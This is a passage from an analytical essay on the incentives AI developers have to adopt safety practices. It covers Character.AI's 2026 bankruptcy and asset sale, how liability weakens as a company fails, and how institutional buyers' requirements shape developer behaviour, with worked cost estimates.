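Insurers or app stores may have applied pressure in private. Advertisers could have too, since Character.AI began to show adverts in mid-2025 and companies don't like their adverts to appear beside conversations about self-harm. Either way, the public record shows that a developer without institutional customers can still change a product substantially. In this case, the change took allegations of several deaths, identifiable victims and families willing to sue. A model that made a cyberattack slightly easier would be much less likely to produce such a case.

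### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, but the company also spent an average of $10m a month on computing in 2025, almost twice its best month's revenue. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal costs. Character.AI had already tried to save money by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. The bankruptcy therefore isn't good evidence that the market punishes unsafe developers.

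It does show how the threat of liability can fade. If the developer of the consumer app in the earlier table had only $5m left for victims to collect, instead of $30m, the safety practice would save it about $33,000 a year instead of $200,000. Lawsuits therefore deter a company less as it fails, which is also when it is most tempted to cut spending on safety.

The sale gave states another chance to apply pressure. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They later set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. The standard sale contract that the company filed in November included none of these conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).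 The contract offered the assets "as is" and didn't count investigations by attorneys general as a serious problem with the assets.

The buyer of a whole company could in principle demand safety improvements before paying, as an institutional buyer can before signing a contract. The terms of the Character.AI sale discouraged such demands. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) describes an earlier $10m bid that put no privacy limits on the buyer. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data.

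The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, offered more than $32m for the app, the brand and the models. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it won't receive any accounts or data of users under 18, but it will receive adults' chat histories. The states' opposition probably helped keep children's data out of the sale. The company says the new owner will maintain its safety standards, but this promise adds no new safeguard. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

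Disney would pay another $20m for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, bringing the total to about $52m. Families who win their cases may have to share what is left with the company's other creditors. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of most of the old company's debts, so the app can continue under an owner that doesn't have to pay for past harm. The new owner can still be sued over harm the app causes after the sale.

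### Whether careless developers will want better customers later

A consumer developer might take precautions now because it hopes to sell to banks or governments later. A developer's customers can change quickly. OpenAI went from earning about 40% of its revenue from businesses to earning more than half within a year. Many app companies would like to make the same shift because business customers tend to spend more than consumers.

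Developers can put off many safety practices until shortly before they need them to make a sale, and the hope of future sales gives them no reason to adopt those practices now. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period of months, so an app company could ignore access controls for years and start on them a few months before approaching its first bank. But a developer can't undo a suicide or recall a dangerous open-weight model, so the chance of losing a future customer over such an event could make it more careful. Still, the federal government was ready to buy Grok again about two months after the chatbot praised Hitler, which suggests that some institutional buyers forgive quickly.

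Even if buyers are unforgiving, the incentive may be small. Suppose the $100m app company has a one-in-five chance of earning $50m a year from demanding buyers, starting three years from now. Suppose also that those buyers would hold a lack of testing today against it, with the same 50% chance of noticing and the same loss of a quarter of their business. Its expected loss would be $1.25m a year, less than half the cost of the $3m testing programme. A company that is running out of money, as Character.AI was, has little reason to spend now to avoid a loss three years away.

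### Whether strict buyers drive developers away

Strict safety requirements could make some developers less safe by leading them to drop the customers who impose them. Suppose a developer makes $2m a year in profit from hospitals, before the cost of meeting their safety requirements. The hospitals require a security programme that costs $1m a year and also protects the developer's other customers. The developer accepts because it still makes $1m. If the hospitals then also require a testing programme that costs $2m a year, the developer would lose $1m a year by serving them. It may stop selling to hospitals and drop the security programme as well, leaving its other customers less protected than before the new requirement.

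The danger is greatest when demanding buyers provide a small share of revenue and ask for expensive practices. These buyers can reduce it by sharing the cost, paying a higher price or introducing requirements gradually. But if the developer would never have adopted any of the practices, losing the hospitals as customers doesn't make its other users less safe.

There is little evidence of developers leaving strict buyers for this reason. Users moved models banned by Civitai to Hugging Face, which shows that they can get around one company's rules, but they weren't looking for other customers. Character.AI described its restrictions on teenagers as more conservative in many respects than its rivals' policies, so some of those teenagers may have moved to other apps, though nobody knows how many.

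The largest developers have been moving towards business customers. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI's business sales grew faster than its consumer sales in 2026. Neither would give up such a large market to avoid a $3m testing programme. Small developers are more likely to make that choice, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost and can use open-weight models to build a consumer app cheaply.
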